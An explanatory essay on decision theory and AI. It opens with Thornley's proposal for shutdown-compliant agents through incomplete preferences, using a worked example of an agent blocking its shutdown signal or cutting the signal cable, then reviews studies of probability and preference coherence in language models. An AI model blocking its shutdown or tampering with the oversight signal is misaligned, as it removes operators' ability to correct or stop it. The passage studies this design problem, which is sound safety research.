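If a capable agent doesn't need complete preferences, a designer could leave gaps in them on purpose. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a set of reading notes on Gustafsson's book, mentions that some proposals for keeping AI systems easy to shut down rely on such gaps. In one of them, by Thornley, the agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. When it is uncertain how long it will run, it ignores any effect its actions have on the probability of each length.

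Suppose an agent runs a workshop, and its operators may shut it down after one day or leave it on for ten. The agent can work normally, or it can first spend some effort blocking the shutdown signal, which makes an early shutdown very unlikely.

| | Probability of one day | Utility if one day | Utility if ten days | Expected utility | Value with fixed weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
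| Block the signal | 0.01 | 1 | 9 | 8.92 | 5 |

An expected utility maximiser weights each length by its probability given the act. Blocking the signal is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.92, so the maximiser blocks it. All the gain comes from making the ten-day outcome more likely.

Thornley's agent doesn't count that gain. One way to model it is to give each length a fixed weight, which is the same for every act:

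value of an act = w × (its utility if one day) + (1 − w) × (its utility if ten days).

With w = 0.5, working normally is worth 6 and blocking the signal is worth 5. The gap is the same for any w, because blocking lowers utility by one unit whichever length occurs. Nothing offsets this loss, so the agent leaves the signal alone.

In the case of the twins, the causal decision theorist also used the same weights for both acts, but only because neither act influences the other twin. Thornley's agent uses the same weights even though blocking the signal influences how long it runs. It may know this and give the two lengths probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, which total one, so the design keeps additive probability. It gives up completeness and averaging by total probability across different lengths.

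These preferences need not expose the agent to sure losses. They have the same structure as those about the egg and the album. Ten days worth 10 is better than ten days worth 9, and neither is better or worse than one day worth 2. A trader could try to move the agent from ten days worth 10 to one day worth 2, and then to ten days worth 9, but under Thornley's rule about past options the agent would refuse the second swap. The design is therefore a counterexample to the idea that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated choices.

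The rule has drawbacks. An agent that gives no weight to running longer also has no reason of its own to prevent accidents. Suppose a repair would lower utility by half a unit and raise the chance of lasting ten days from 0.6 to 0.95. With the utilities for normal work, an expected utility maximiser makes the repair because it raises expected utility from 6.8 to 9.1. Thornley's agent counts only the lost half unit and skips the repair, although its operators would probably want it done.

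The design also gives the agent no reason to protect the shutdown signal. If cutting the cable that carries the signal would make the work go slightly better, whether the agent runs for one day or ten, the agent will cut it. The fixed weights only stop it from accepting worse results in order to stay on. Operators would need some other way to make it leave the cable intact.

The rule that protects the agent from money pumps can also conflict with the agent's design. Suppose the agent once turned down ten days worth 10 and chose one day worth 2. The rule now forbids it to take ten days worth 9, so it acts as if it wanted an early shutdown. An agent that remembers many such choices could gradually acquire what amounts to a preference about how long it runs, which the design was supposed to prevent. Treating each decision separately would avoid this, but it would let a trader carry out the pump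 one decision at a time.

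## Do current language models satisfy them?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can get a model's probability for an event by asking it to write down a number, or by asking a yes-or-no question and reading off the probability that the next token is "yes". To study preferences, they usually describe two outcomes and ask which one the model would prefer. These tests measure the model's answers, which may or may not reflect anything as stable as a belief or a desire.

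### An event and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two models on 160 short texts, each with exactly three possible labels. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked, in separate questions, whether each label was right, whether it was not right, and whether one of the other two was right. The models were TypeSafe's Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. For Qwen, they tried both ways of getting a probability.

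| | Jev | Qwen, "yes" token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of P(A) + P(not A) | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5, out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Qwen's probabilities add up to too little with one method and too much with the other, even on the same questions, so we can infer little about one method from results with the other.

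Two biases account for Jev's average errors. Exactly one label is right, so additive probabilities must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for pairs of labels. Jev's probabilities average 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for pairs joined by "or". On average, the three single labels therefore total 3 × 0.047 = 0.141 too much, and P(A or B) falls short of P(A) + P(B) by 0.043 + 2 × 0.047 = 0.137. The average of P(A) + P(B or C) is only 0.004 above one because the two biases nearly cancel, so checking that average alone would not reveal either bias.

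Randomness explains little of this. Jev's answers to identical requests vary enough to produce an average miss of about 0.013, a fifth of the 0.064 in the table. Wording may explain more, since Jev's probabilities for "not A" and "B or C", which describe the same event, differ by 0.060 on average. The results come from only two models, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1.

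### How large a Dutch book?

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return, which had to fall in one of four ranges. Four ranges can be combined into 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each question went to a fresh session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. They then computed the bets with the largest guaranteed profit for total stakes of $1.

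In one case, the model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave "one or the other" 0.8167. A bettor can buy a bet from the model on each range that pays a third of a dollar if it wins, and sell the model a bet with the same payout on the combined event. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about $0.011. This figure also measures how far the answers are from coherence, because the smallest adjustment that makes them add up is to raise the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lower the third by the same amount.

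The average guaranteed profit ranged from $0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's probabilities coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, to study what affects coherence. Adding a real news headline about the company reduced coherence, as did irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as that they had had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. One of the largest effects came from a note in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A coherent forecaster could treat that hunch as evidence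 about one event, but would then have to lower the probability of its negation. If the note pulls both answers towards 0.7, they total more than one.

Sampling was not the main cause here either, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repeats and averaging the repeats helped only modestly. However, asking about all 14 events in one prompt cut the profit to about what rounding would produce. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports a similar effect for dice rolls. When one prompt asked about both an event and its complement, the two probabilities almost always added up to one.

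A model that has just written 0.3 for an event can get 0.7 for the complement by subtraction. Agreement between the two answers therefore doesn't show that the model has coherent credences that separate questions fail to reveal. People who ask the two questions in different conversations may still get probabilities that don't sum to 1, because the model can't see its first answer when it gives the second.

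### Reasoning through a hidden cause

Additivity also constrains answers that involve conditional probabilities. In an example from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper called the Gazette is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its track record. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the Gazette is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 that the plant will close if it isn't. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

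0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate sessions and compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). Near a probability of 0.5, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

When a model's probabilities for an event and its negation don't sum to one, the gap can come from random variation or from a lasting conflict between the answers. If each answer is 0.45 or 0.55 at random, a single pair may total 0.9 or 1.1, but the average total is one. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained.

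| Model | Developer | Average gap | Lasting gap | Lasting gap clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.12 | 0.00 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 0.21 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 0.26 | 0.11 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes |

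(The lasting gap is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap.)

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers fall on both sides of agreement, so asking several times and averaging would help. Gemini's answers miss agreement in the same direction however the question is worded. These estimates rest on only 83 cases, so the differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table.

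Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the difficulty, since no model's average gap was above 0.055 on invented problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the target was a conjunction of several claims and the evidence was given in words such as "usually", ranging from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models nearly met the simpler requirement that the probabilities of the possible hidden causes total one, with a median error of at most 0.02.

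Longer reasoning didn't make the models' answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek used about 16,900. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers.

In every model, the direct answer was less accurate when the gap was large. Its error was two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. This is partly because two conflicting answers to the same question can't both be right, but it still means users can spot unreliable answers before they know the outcome.

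Training for accuracy may also improve coherence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes two earlier results on AI forecasters. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between forecasts of related events, even in models that reasoned at length. Chandak and colleagues then trained a model with rewards for forecasting real outcomes, and its inconsistencies fell although the training did not target them. This second result somewhat supports the argument that ordinary pressure for good results pushes AI systems towards coherence.

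### Ranking 500 outcomes

In the best-known experiment on preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

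The probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply as models grew, and was below 1% for the largest models. Random choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their method, the utility of each outcome x varies at random around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

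Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better the fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

A good fit of this kind is evidence of a stable ranking, but not of the averaging rule. Suppose a model prefers the news "early or on time" to "early", and "early" to "on time". Utilities of 12, 10 and 6 would predict these choices perfectly, but the choices violate the averaging rule, which puts "early or on time" between the other two. Any transitive ranking of a finite list can be represented by a utility function. The averaging rule applies only when some items on the list are combinations of others, and the fit treats every item as unrelated to the rest.

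The experiment also provides little evidence about completeness in the sense that matters for money pumps. Mazeika and colleagues treat reliably choosing the same outcome as a sign of completeness, and larger models do so more often. But an agent with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also have to answer "A" or "B". Thornley's test of slightly improving one option could reveal this gap in its preferences, but if a model's choices are noisy, a small improvement might have no visible effect even when the model is indifferent.

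### Utilities of lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utility for a lottery matches the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. They had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as well as ordinary outcomes, and fitted a utility to each lottery from these comparisons. The average absolute difference between the fitted utility and the weighted average decreased with model size.

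They also used events whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself. For example, the more capable models gave "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" a utility roughly equal to the expected utility over the individual candidates. The gap between the two again shrank with capability, with a correlation of −0.68 between the gap and the models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

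The fitting procedure doesn't force a lottery's utility to equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so the shrinking difference between the two is evidence that the more capable models come closer to expected utility. But the difference may still be large. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and we can't tell from the trend how well a current model does.

A model could also fail this test without violating any axiom. The fitted gaps between outcomes depend on how reliably the model chooses one over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose a model is indifferent between some outcome and an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 1, that outcome has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility of 0.5. If the fitted scale puts both the outcome and the lottery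 at 0.7, the test records an error of 0.2, even though the model's preferences may be coherent.

### Testing the axioms one by one

Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, and that its choices were almost perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function. However, a test with only two goods has fewer ways to reveal inconsistency. He also reports that in 2026 Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used extra reasoning. Potash found that more reasoning made no difference for probabilities, so its benefits may depend on the task.

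Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices that a model makes in a single token, without reasoning first. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. For models whose internal calculations can be inspected, they could measure the strength of each preference directly from the scores that determine the next token.

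Every model was averse to risk, to different degrees. Their choices were transitive or very nearly so, and they almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both return and risk. They were less consistent when irrelevant features changed. Moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. These shifts rarely reversed a choice unless the model was close to indifferent.

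Some of the names in this study are misleading. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" concerns adding options to a menu, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom concerns adding a shared branch to two lotteries. "Completeness" means only that the model answers with one of the listed options. Risk aversion alone doesn't violate expected utility theory. A model could therefore do well on these tests and still make the Allais choices.

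### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model's utilities guide its behaviour, it should work harder for an outcome it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities separately for outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case.

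They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the task and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged the pieces from the two versions without knowing which was which.

| Comparison | Side expected to be better | How often it won |
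|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or none | Strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | No outcome | 59.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect in the expected direction. The tasks and the judges are unlikely to explain this result, because direct instructions to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Most models could therefore have done better, and the judges could detect the improvement.

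An expected utility maximiser might also ignore the sponsor. Extra effort is worth the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, so raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 1 for a prize worth 10, and 0.2 for a prize worth 2. A maximiser that was indifferent to effort would do its best in both cases, but these models weren't doing their best. A maximiser that didn't believe the sponsor would also treat both prizes alike, because it would expect its effort to have no effect on either. The models wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this second explanation. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and that training could lower quality whether or not the model believes the promise.

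Mazeika and colleagues found a closer match between utilities and free answers. In one question, they asked which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because fitted utilities help predict which outcome a model will name when asked to choose, but don't seem to predict how well the model will work to bring it about. It would therefore be premature to infer from a coherent ranking that a model pursues what it ranks highly.

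### Option order, sampling and refusals

If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, asking in both orders and combining the answers produces an even split. This corrects the ranking, but it makes a bias toward the first option listed look like indifference between the outcomes.

Combining samples can also create a cycle that is absent from every individual answer. Suppose that each time a model answers, it adopts the ranking of one of the three directors in Bales's example, chosen at random. Each ranking is transitive, but the model will choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X, so its majority choices form a cycle. Conversely, averaging can hide conflicts that a trader could exploit one answer at a time.

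A related problem is deciding which answers should agree, since the same model can write as an economist in one conversation and a novelist in another. Andrews suggests testing for coherence within a single role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. He cites work from 2025 in which giving a model a specialist role made its budget choices less consistent. Someone who uses the same model in many roles may still care whether its answers conflict across them.

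Refusal training can subtly distort measured preferences. If a model has learned to avoid a sensitive subject, it may reject every option that mentions it. Because it does so reliably, the outcome gets a low utility and the fit improves. A learned reluctance to encourage gambling could also lower the utility of a lottery whose prizes are all harmless, which would look as if the model had failed to average the prizes' utilities. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals from their comparison of harmful outcomes, but that doesn't remove milder effects of the training. Testing a model before and after refusal training would help to measure them.

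### A direct test of averaging

The election example comes closest to testing the averaging rule on a disjunction, because "a Democrat wins" is true exactly when one of several people wins. But we can't tell from an overall error that shrinks with capability whether a particular disjunction ranks between its parts, or whether the model weights the parts by its own stated probabilities. The other experiments on preferences described here don't compare the value of "A or B" with the values of A and B. A direct test would elicit P(A), P(B), U(A), U(B) and U(A or B).

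Suppose a city will use a donation to build exactly one of a hospital, a park and a car park. The researcher gives the model some background about the city and asks for the probability of each. To measure utilities, the researcher can match each piece of news, such as "the city will build the hospital", with a lottery between a very good outcome and a very bad one, as in the holiday example. This assumes that the model handles lotteries with stated chances coherently, which the researcher needs to check separately.

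Say the hospital has a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 0.9, and the park has a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 0.6. The averaging rule requires

U(hospital or park) = (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6)/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.70.

| Measured utility of "hospital or park" | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Better than either part, which no probabilities can justify |
| 0.80 | A weight of 2/3 on the hospital, although the model thinks it less likely |
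| 0.75 | Equal weights, ignoring the probabilities |
| 0.70 | The averaging rule |
| 0.60 | The value of the worse part |

In general, the weight that the model gives to A is

[U(A or B) − U(B)] / [U(A) − U(B)],

and it should equal P(A)/[P(A) + P(B)]. The estimate is sensitive to error when A and B are almost equally good. In the example, an error of 0.05 in the utility of "hospital or park" changes the weight by 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, so the researcher should use outcomes that are further apart. A simpler version needs no numbers at all. If the model prefers the hospital to the park, it should also prefer "the hospital" to "the hospital or the park", and prefer that to "the park".

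The same procedure can test impartiality if two equally good outcomes replace couriers A and B. Their relative probability should be the same whether the researcher joins them to a better outcome or a worse one, and it should match the model's stated probabilities.

Some readers take "the hospital or the park" to suggest that the two are equally likely, so the researcher should also use "the city will not build the car park", which is true in exactly the same cases. Li and colleagues' results give reason to expect that models will respond differently to the two descriptions. Using everyday outcomes like these should also limit the effects of refusal training, and switching the order of the options would show whether a model prefers whichever option is listed first.

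The test would be worth running both in separate sessions and in a single prompt, where a model can calculate the average from the numbers it has already given. A model that passes in a single prompt but fails in separate sessions can apply the rule when all the numbers are in the prompt, but the values it gives to separate pieces of news don't follow the rule.
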